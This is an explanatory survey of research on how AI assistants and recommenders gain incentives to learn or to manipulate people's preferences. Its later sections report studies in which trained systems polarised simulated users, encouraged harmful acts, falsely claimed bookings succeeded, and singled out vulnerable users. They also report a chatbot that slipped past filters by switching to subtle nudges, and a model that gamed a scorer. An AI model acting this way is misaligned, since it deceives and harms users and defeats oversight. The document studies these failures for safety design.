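A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. A fixed reward function says how much each step is worth. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues let that function change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a separate reward function R_θ for each possible value of θ, and one transition rule covers both the world and the person:

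P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Here θ is the person's whole cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they judge an action, including beliefs and moods. It isn't hidden, unlike the θ of the earlier sections. In this model, the designer knows every reward function and how each action changes θ, so the only open question is which θ's reward function to use to score each step.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

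| Bob's state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the example is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

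Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's state at that step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracy theories every time loses 100 at the first step, while Bob is still in his natural state, and earns 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but showing the theories earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

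A designer could protect Bob by making the system look only one or two steps ahead. But in another of their examples, clickbait gets more reward at first and then leaves users disillusioned, so a short horizon makes the bad choice optimal. They also prove a result about long horizons, for models with two reward functions and a change that the system can't undo. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then changing the person is optimal for any long enough horizon.

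Judging everything by Bob's final state is worse, because showing conspiracy theories is then the better-scoring choice even over a single step. Bob judges the step after it has converted him and gives it 100, against 10 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, since a rater judges an answer after reading it.

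### Lock-in

Initial reward scores every step by θ0. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system earns 10 a step by doing nothing and loses 100 whenever it shows him a conspiracy theory, whatever he would think of it afterwards, so it does nothing.

If Bob is already in the influenced state when the system starts, the same rule gives the system a reward of 100 for every conspiracy theory it shows him. If he later returns to his natural state by chance and wants no more of them, the system still gets 100 for showing him one, which returns him to the influenced state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward function from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for the same thing again. Scoring an assistant on θ0 has the same defect in the holiday case. If a customer learns that the mountain hut has no heating and now prefers the coast, the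 assistant still gets its point for booking the hut.

Initial reward can also push people away from the preference it uses. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and hates it. By his original preference, every further poem is a success, while as a poet he would score each step at −10. His unhappiness doesn't raise the assistant's score, so it is a side effect, and the assistant need not have an instrumental control incentive on it. Carroll and colleagues define influence more broadly, so that it covers this case. Under their definition, an objective gives an incentive for influence if, under every optimal policy, θ develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

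### Eight objectives compared

The table gives the optimal policies that Carroll and colleagues report for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and Derek, who starts with his ambition. An objective here is a rule for choosing the preference used to score each step.

| Objective | Preference that judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current one | Show conspiracy theories | Leave alone |
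| Final reward | The last one | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The first one | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Do nothing | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage |
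| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and each must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Do nothing | Leave alone |

They conclude that every objective either allows influence that seems undesirable in some example or is too cautious to be practical. The two that behave acceptably for both Bob and Derek do so by choosing inaction. ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, does sometimes permit influence. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all rate either career above staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one.

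Real-time reward can favor influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after the influence. Suppose that before any influence, the person values doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and afterwards values them at 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. Over two steps, inaction scores 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing the person once and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. The gain comes entirely from treating the two versions' ratings as comparable. If the influence only made the person rate everything higher, the higher score would not reflect a real benefit.

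Carroll and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't always determine the right objective. In an example with the same numbers as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while tired and welcomes them once she is energised. Many people who object to what the system does to Bob would approve of the nudges, but a rule that depends only on states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike.

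### Scoring on a prediction for the original user

A designer can try to cut the path that gives an agent an incentive to change a person's preferences, instead of choosing which of those preferences to score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Cutting every path from the decision to θ1, or every path from θ1 to the score, is therefore enough to rule out intentional changes to θ1.

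Everitt and colleagues cut the link between the preference and the score. In their content recommendation diagram, influenced opinions affect clicks. They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the score, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that suit the user.

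The model has to predict what the user would click on before the system's recommendations influence them. A model trained on ordinary click records could learn that reading nine polarising posts makes people click on a tenth, and using it to score the system would then reward the system for creating that appetite. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

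The redesign has a drawback for an assistant that is supposed to learn: if the system can see the model that scores it, learning anything else about the user can't raise its score. On the graph, the model blocks the path from original opinions to the score, just as the customer's written request did in an earlier example. An agency that scored its assistant by a fixed customer file would remove the assistant's reason to lead the customer, but also its reason to ask anything. If the agency updated the file from customers' answers, asking would again help the assistant's score. But unless the agency corrected for the wording, leading questions would help too, because the changed preference would affect the score through the file.

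This drawback seems acceptable for a recommender with plenty of earlier data on its users, but an assistant meeting a new customer would need someone else to learn the customer's preferences first.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues cut the path into the preference instead. The designer first decides which variables are delicate, here the preference, and chooses a default action. The next step is to work out how the delicate variables would have developed after the default. Each candidate action a then gets the score

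U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is the default action and Z(ā) is the delicate state that would have followed it. In the definition of an instrumental control incentive, the preference responds to an alternative decision and everything else stays put. Here everything responds to the decision except the preference.

In a small demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent, with the person's position as the delicate state, scores the short path as though the person were still blocking it, so it takes the long path and gets 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues made a tenth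 of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The agent gets no credit for changing the delicate state, but it doesn't try to preserve it either.

The designer can estimate Z(ā) in one of three ways:

- simulate what would happen under a default policy that the designer trusts
- use a rule for how the delicate state usually drifts
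- hold the state at its present value

Farquhar and colleagues point out that freezing a model of the user's preferences, as in the predicted-clicks design, amounts to holding the state at its present value.

In the two-question holiday example, the natural default is the neutral question. The assistant's training then treats every customer as though they had kept θ0, both when they answer and when the agency scores the booking. Asking either question earns 8 and asking nothing earns 5, so the assistant still has reason to ask. But it is indifferent between the two wordings, so if the leading question were slightly quicker to send, the assistant would send it, and a quarter of real customers would change their minds.

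This is why the proposal depends on stability, the condition that influence is unlikely to do harm when the system has no incentive to exert it. Farquhar and colleagues note that this condition could fail if the posts that best fit someone's present world-view are also the ones that radicalise them, because a system designed only to interest them would then radicalise them anyway. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences still drifted under path-specific objectives, though more slowly.

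The method also needs a causal graph and a moral decision about what counts as delicate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent that can't see part of the delicate state can't compute the objective itself, although a designer who knows that part can. When the delicate state is what a customer wants, the designer usually doesn't know it either.

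### Learning that the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and colleagues start with an agent that learns its reward function while acting. They describe the learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R given the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The agent's actions can therefore affect which reward function is used to evaluate them.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, written μ, which the agent can discover but not alter:

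P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

A reward learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function the agent ends up with is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

In their example of the child who asks a parent about a career, what matters is what the child believes about the parents.

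- **The parents always agree.** The child doesn't know which career they favour, but either parent will reveal it. The process is uninfluenceable.
- **Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss.** Both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the process is unriggable. But when they would disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career, so the process is influenceable.
- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable.

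Nobody's opinion changes in any of these cases. The child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask, so a designer who checked only for changed opinions would miss the problem.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a sure loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by one point under both reward functions, the child still asks her and becomes a banker for 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father leads to medicine, which is worth only 1. Unriggable processes rule out such sacrifices but still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Its chance of ending up with a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the program still reverses the reward because losing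 on purpose is easier than winning.

In the grid version of the career problem by Armstrong and colleagues, with independent parents, the agent went to the father because he was nearer, and expected a value of 5.2. Its policy was worth only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, which Armstrong and colleagues took as correct.

The leading holiday question is riggable because it raises the chance that the assistant ends up serving a coast-lover from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose another message converted a fifth of the coast-lovers to the mountains and a fifth of the mountain-lovers to the coast. The average chance of serving a coast-lover would stay at 0.5, so the message would pass the test for unriggability even though it changed the minds of a fifth of all customers. It would pass only while the assistant knew nothing about the individual customer, because the condition has to hold after every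 possible history.

To make any learning process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues fix a default policy and use the reward function that the agent would have learned by following it. They compare this to instructions in an envelope. If an agent must maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. If it must maximise what they would have written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by forging the note. In the causal diagram, an arrow from the environment to the reward function replaces the arrow from the agent's history.

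In the grid, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so the corrected agent took the longer walk to her and earned 5.0. It would have ignored the father's answer unless that answer was evidence about hers. The designer had in effect settled any disagreement between the parents in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that lets people modify the reward function while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging has to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

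The equivalent for the holiday assistant is to score each booking by θ0, the answer the customer would have given to the neutral question. The table compares the expected scores under this design with those under the others, using the earlier payoffs of 10 and 6.

| What the score depends on | No question | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's later preference θ1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
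| A fixed file that gives each holiday a 50 per cent chance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A path-specific objective with the neutral question as default | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| What the customer would have answered to the neutral question | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

Only the last design gives the assistant a positive reason to avoid the leading question. Even under that design, the assistant could gain by changing θ1 in a way that made answers more revealing, as in the landslide example.

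### Tampering with beliefs instead of rewards

Several of these ideas began as defences against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever determines its reward, for instance by rewriting its reward function. The analysis behind these defences often assumes that the person's real preference is fixed and that the agent can tamper only with the machine's record of it. But an agent that talks to people may also be able to change what they believe, and so what they really want. Adding an arrow to the causal diagram from the agent's messages to the person's beliefs reopens some of the paths that the defences closed.

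Some assistants, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, have no reward function of their own and learn directly from what the person says and does. If the person's preference is fixed, such an assistant gains nothing by corrupting the evidence, because it would only mislead itself. But if the preference can change, the assistant's messages can again affect its score by changing the preference, so it can gain by making people want whatever is easy to provide.

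Another defence is to have the agent judge all future outcomes by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by acquiring an easier one. But if the agent foresees that people will update that function, it has a reason to prevent the update. Suppose a customer tells an assistant to find the cheapest flights, but would ask for trains if they learned how much the flights pollute. The assistant does better on its current instruction if the customer never finds out. An agent built to ignore future updates has no reason to prevent them, but it plans as though its instructions will never change and may behave erratically when they do.

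One reply is to score the agent on a counterfactual, as Armstrong and colleagues do, using what the person would have wanted after a safe default conversation. The agent could still be useful even if its designers knew which conversation was safe. Knowing that a list of questions is harmless doesn't tell them the answers, and the agent could choose which of those questions to ask a particular customer. So the objection that the designers could hold the conversation themselves, and wouldn't need the agent to ask anything, seems too strong.

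Designers could also prevent agents from benefiting from their own influence by using each person's feedback only to train the next agent. This suits systems that learn from batches of ratings, but not an assistant that asks a question and then makes a booking based on the reply. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed a related scheme that moves recommenders between groups of users. Farquhar and colleagues found that it weakens the incentive to influence users but doesn't remove it, because the recommenders return to the same users every few steps.

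A third possibility is to have a reviewer read a summary of how a message is meant to change the recipient's beliefs, and block the message if the change looks bad. This assumes that a description of a persuasive argument is less persuasive than the argument itself. It also takes a good deal of the reviewer's time, and poor summaries would make the reviews unreliable.

### Changes that people would welcome

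None of these designs distinguishes good influence from bad. Farquhar and colleagues partly address this, because their agent still responds to changes it didn't cause. If the customer reads elsewhere that the hut has no heating and comes to prefer the coast, an assistant that updates its estimate of the customer's preferences before each decision will book the coast.

But suppose only the assistant knows about the heating. If the default action is to say nothing, the path-specific score is calculated as if the customer still wants the hut, so the assistant gains nothing by telling them. The designer could put the warning into the default, but would then have to think of every useful warning in advance. The problem is worse for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose main purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses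 some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie was about to question them himself.

The heating case might have a simpler solution. The customer wanted a warm room all along and was only mistaken about the hut, so a designer could hold the taste fixed and score bookings by what the customer would choose with correct beliefs. Carroll and colleagues discuss this option and agree that it is odd to call a change of belief a change of reward function. They doubt that designers can separate tastes from beliefs in practice, because current methods for learning rewards from human feedback mix both with moods and biases. Separating them also requires value judgements about which beliefs count as correct.

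Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject fixed preferences as the target. They argue that designers should govern how a person's preferences develop, so that the changes rest on good information, resist manipulation and are ones the person would endorse on reflection. These criteria would distinguish Bob from Diana, which the reward numbers can't do, but somebody still has to decide what counts as endorsement on reflection.

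They also argue, from research on how people form preferences, that asking someone what they want is itself an intervention. This is a serious problem for the designs above because each relies on a baseline (a user model, a default action or a parent to ask first). If the wording of a question partly creates the preference, there may be no fact about what the customer wanted before anyone asked, and whoever chooses the supposedly neutral wording partly determines the answer.

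The objection is strongest where preferences are weak. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when they were uncertain to begin with. A customer who is terrified of heights will turn down the mountains however the assistant words the question, so θ0 is a good baseline for that customer.

### The need for a model of how people change

A designer who scores an action by what someone would have wanted after a different message has to predict the effect of a message that nobody sent. In mild cases, an experiment can estimate the average effect. An agency could ask a random half of its customers the neutral question and the other half the leading question. Suppose 50 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second name the coast. If the agency assumes that the leading question never puts anyone off the coast, it can infer that the question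 converts half of the mountain-lovers. It still can't tell which customers were converted, so it can't say whether a particular booking matched θ0.

Designers may be unable to get the data for stronger influence. To learn how far a system could shift someone's political views, a designer might have to expose people to the kind of persuasion the system is supposed to avoid.

Designers can do without such a model by holding the preference at its starting value, but that brings back lock-in. They can reduce this by measuring the preference again every few months. Each new measurement includes whatever the assistant changed since the last one, so an assistant that plans past the next measurement has a reason to influence it. Planning only up to the next measurement removes that reason, but the assistant's side effects can still accumulate across measurements.

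Even a perfect model of people wouldn't settle which preference to use. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer knew every reward function and how each action changes people, yet none of the eight objectives they compared did well in all of their examples.

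## What simulations and tests of AI systems show

Researchers have mostly tested the two incentives separately. Some build assistants that ask people what they want, and measure how well the assistants then serve them. Others reward a system for clicks or ratings and check whether it starts to change the people who give them. In all the experiments below, a program simulates the person, so the experimenters decide in advance whether a preference can change.

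### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built is called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It runs on a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots, and needs no extra training. When someone makes an ambiguous request, REVOIR works through four steps:

1. The model proposes several hypotheses about what the person wants and scores each one for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
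2. The model drafts an action and estimates how well it would serve a person with each hypothesised intent. The weighted average, minus the cost of the action, is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it imagines the answer that each hypothesised person would give, updates the probabilities and drafts a new action.
4. REVOIR averages the estimated values of those new actions and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer. If the best question beats acting now, REVOIR asks it.

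In the holiday example with payoffs of 10 and 6, acting at once is worth 5 and a neutral question leads to 8. REVOIR would ask as long as the exchange cost less than 3. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the 8, not for the difference of 3.)

REVOIR also allows for people who correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose a booking is free to undo, so the assistant could book the coast for everyone and wait for complaints. Half of the customers would be happy, and the other half would ask for the mountains instead, which lowers their score by k. The expected score is 5 + 0.5 × (6 − k), or 8 − k/2. Asking first scores 8 minus the points lost by answering a question, which every customer has to do. So acting first is better if a correction lowers a customer's score by less than twice as much as a question does.

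### Results on household tasks and ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a test of hidden preferences in a text-based simulated house from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An assistant prepares breakfast for 16 invented people. Each has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, five or six of which apply to a typical task. Patel and colleagues wrote the preferences by hand, along with small programs that check whether the finished breakfast satisfies them. A language model plays the person and answers the assistant's questions.

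The table compares REVOIR with results that Patel and colleagues published for the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B. "Familiar" people are those whose preferences the assistant could learn from beforehand, through training or examples in its prompt.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
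| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned assistant while asking about a fifth as many questions. The assistant that always asked did worse than REVOIR with examples, despite getting ten times as many answers. Patel and colleagues had already noticed that language models often fail to act on preferences they have just been given. Even the assistant that had full information failed to satisfy a third of the preferences, so better questions alone could not have satisfied every preference.

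Much of REVOIR's gain seems to come from how it tracks what the person might want, rather than from its rule for asking alone. The figures for REVOIR come from a version that tracks each possible preference separately. Without examples, a version that used the same rule but weighed whole sets of preferences at once satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting.

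The second test, CondAmbigQA, has 2,000 questions with more than one valid reading. The answer to "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" depends on whether the person means the 1947 film or a remake. One language model plays a person with a particular reading in mind, and another scores the final answer from 0 to 1. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.49 when it answered straight away and 0.62 when it was given the correct answer to reword. REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55. It asked two to six questions, depending on how many words it could use before a penalty applied.

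At the largest word budget, a variant that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty asked nine questions and scored 0.54, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.55. Drawing 20 responses and taking a vote was more accurate than REVOIR on this model, scoring 0.56, but processed over three times as much text. When the simulated person could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on corrections, as the holiday calculation would suggest. At the largest budget, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections.

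An assistant can score well on a test without learning the person's intent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, often answered immediately with a list covering every interpretation of the question, such as the actor in each version of a film. When the model used more reasoning effort, these direct answers outscored every method that asked questions, because the scoring did not penalise irrelevant extras. A holiday assistant can't do the same, since it can't book both the coast and the mountains.

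Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had nine people read logged conversations from this test. In 72 of 89 cases, they agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory. In most of the other cases, the simulated user rejected an answer that the person would have accepted. But the nine people judged only finished conversations, so the results are weak evidence of how people would have answered the questions themselves.

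### Questions with different stakes and costs

Dong and colleagues define the value of information as the gain from asking a question over acting immediately, and subtract a fixed penalty per question. Their assistant asks only multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so it can list every possible answer in advance. It asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

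They tested the rule in four settings:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points
- predicting which of three flights someone would choose, given five earlier choices
- shopping online from a request with details missing

The assistant matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough, and Dong and colleagues tuned these separately for each setting. On the combined guessing and diagnosis task, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage depended on the cost of a question:

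| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

With accurate estimates, the rule would never do worse on average than asking nothing, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the cost. The loss at the highest cost therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which may partly explain the overestimate.

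Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask clarifying questions for a separate agent handling shop and airline requests. The model's reward was the increase in the probability it assigned to the user's true goal after hearing the answer. This training raised the agents' success rate by 3.7 per cent on average and added only 0.3 steps. The researchers had to make the simulated user less forthcoming during training, because a user who revealed the goal in reply to any vague question would let the model get the reward without learning to ask good ones.

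### What happens when a question moves the intent

All of these methods treat the person's intent as fixed before the conversation starts. This is correct for a disease, because asking about a cough does not change the illness. For a choice between flights it is an assumption that could be wrong, but the formula is the same. The checking programs in the household test also hold the preferences fixed, so the assistant is in effect scored on θ0, and a leading question that drew a misleading answer could only hurt its score. These tests can therefore measure how well an assistant learns preferences, but they can't reveal an incentive to influence them, because the preferences can't change.

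The guarantee by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that asking is never worse than acting at once depends on the same assumption. The guarantee applies to an assistant that chooses from a fixed list of actions. It leaves out the burden of asking, so asking can still be a mistake if the person's effort outweighs the improvement.

In practice REVOIR has no fixed list, because the language model drafts new actions after each answer. For this case they prove a weaker result. Suppose all scores lie within a range of width D, and the model independently writes K drafts, each of which comes within ε of the best possible score with probability at least 1 − δ. The best draft then falls short of the best possible action, on average, by at most

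ε + (D − ε)δ^K

Asking is sure to help if perfect use of the answer would gain more than a certain bound. For scores from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, that bound is about 0.08 with five drafts but about 0.53 with one. REVOIR wrote only one draft per answer in the question-answering test, so with these numbers the guarantee would have been too weak to matter there.

Neither result holds if a question changes the intent and the assistant is scored on the new intent. In the earlier jellyfish example, an assistant that assumed fixed intents would value asking at 13 and acting at 10, so it would ask and earn only 6.

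Because of the same mistake, such an assistant expects the same score from the neutral question and the leading one, even when the leading one would score higher. A designer might fix this by giving the assistant a more accurate model of how questions affect people. But if the score still depended on θ1, the more accurate model would give the assistant a reason to choose the leading question.

Even when intents never change, an assistant can overvalue a leading question. REVOIR and the assistant by Dong and colleagues both score a question by how good their next action would look under their updated beliefs, and a language model does the updating. Suppose the model's imagined customer always gives in to the remark about June and answers "the coast". If the model then treats that answer as proof that the customer wants the coast, the question's estimated score, with payoffs of 10 and 6, is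 10, against 8 for the neutral question. The true expected score is 5. Correct updating would prevent this error, because an answer that every customer gives is no evidence of what any of them prefers. A designer could check for the error by averaging the updated beliefs over all the imagined answers and comparing the result with the belief before the question.

### Recommenders that moved simulated users

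Tests of influence began with recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose taste is a direction on a circle. All users start near 130 degrees and drift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. Around two points on the circle, they choose less randomly, which makes it easier to get more engagement from them.

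Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise it over a whole series of recommendations. They then scored the same choices by users' taste at the time, by their initial taste, and by the taste they would have developed if the posts had been random.

| Recommender | Taste at the time | Initial taste | Taste after random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
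| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalties for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender improved on the first measure but did worse on the other two. If it had only become better at finding out what users liked, it should have improved on all three, so its advantage came from changing users' tastes to suit it. The recommender trained on immediate engagement also changed users' tastes, but less. Its training did not reward changes that raised engagement later, so the shift was a side effect.

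A real user's initial taste cannot be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer tastes from past choices, given an assumption about how people choose. The model correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without penalties, but it overrated the version without penalties, estimating its score on initial taste at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. They acknowledge choosing the setup so that a recommender would act on its incentive. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can learn to act on the incentive, but not how often this would happen on a real platform.

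In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The simulation assumes that posts from the opposing side make a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, which is loosely based on studies of social media users. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The recommender cannot see these probabilities and learns from clicks.

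With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the series learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, at first giving up about 0.3 expected clicks each time. In the second half, when these users had become more partisan, it mostly showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse for right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it followed their existing tastes. The system acted on both incentives in turn because it had to learn which side a user was on before it knew which posts would polarise them.

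To test whether a recommender exploits this influence, Evans and Kasirzadeh ask, much like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if posts didn't affect preferences. They didn't train a second recommender under that condition, so their evidence is the order of the recommendations. That order is still hard to explain any other way, because the recommender showed right-wing posts to a user it had already identified as left-wing, which would have lost clicks if posts didn't affect preferences. But the gain was small, since a simple rule that tried sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one got about as many clicks.

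### Chatbots trained on ratings

Similar behaviour appeared when Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The chatbot developed harmful habits within a few rounds of training, in four kinds of conversation:

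- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it.
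- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the user had the desire or opinion before the chatbot replied, so the chatbot was pandering to it. The other two sets of conversations come closer to changing what someone wants. In one reply in the booking conversations, the chatbot asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather. Like the remark about June, this question moves people towards an outcome the assistant can deliver, in this case not taking the trip.

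In the advice conversations, users start out undecided, so comparing their choices before and after training shows how many decisions the training changed. But Williams and colleagues made users who took the harmful step enjoy it and rate later replies more highly, a setup they call unrealistic.

In a repeat of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, treating everyone else properly. It used what it learned about people to choose its targets, as did the holiday assistant, which gained from seeing θ0 only because it then knew whom to nudge.

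Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users away from booking more often. A filter can easily catch a false statement, but a nudge such as a question about the weather looks harmless. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the effects of the harmful training, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

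Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, still small by current standards. They tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, which should in theory increase manipulation, but the training was too unstable to show any increase. They ran no tests with real users, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who judged their answers.

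### Newer training on simulated people

Developers now routinely train assistants on simulated users, and the newer work still keeps the user's preference fixed. *PB-GRPO* (2026) describes agents that learn to infer a hidden preference from cues in conversation. One simulated user wants practical advice, and another wants patient listening instead of solutions. The preference is part of a persona written in advance, and a language model judges how well the conversation satisfied it. As in the household test, an agent can't improve its score by changing the preference.

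*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a different design, in which an assistant maximises a simulated user's average rating over several turns. The user's intent is set beforehand, but the user gives the ratings during the conversation. All the assistants trained this way improved on the original model. The ratings alone can't show whether they did so by serving the intent better or by winning the user over, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did to get its thumbs up.

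The table sets out what each experiment could detect.

| Study | Incentive it could detect | Could it tell a learned preference from a produced one? |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Value of information | No, because the intent was fixed |
| Dong and colleagues | Value of information | No, because the intent was fixed |
| Deng and colleagues | Value of information | No, because the goal was fixed |
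| *PB-GRPO* | Value of information | No, because the preference was fixed |
| *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* | Either, mixed together in the ratings | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | Instrumental control incentive | Yes, by scoring the same choices on initial tastes |
| *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* | Both | Largely, from the order of recommendations |
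| Williams and colleagues | Instrumental control incentive | Only where users started undecided |

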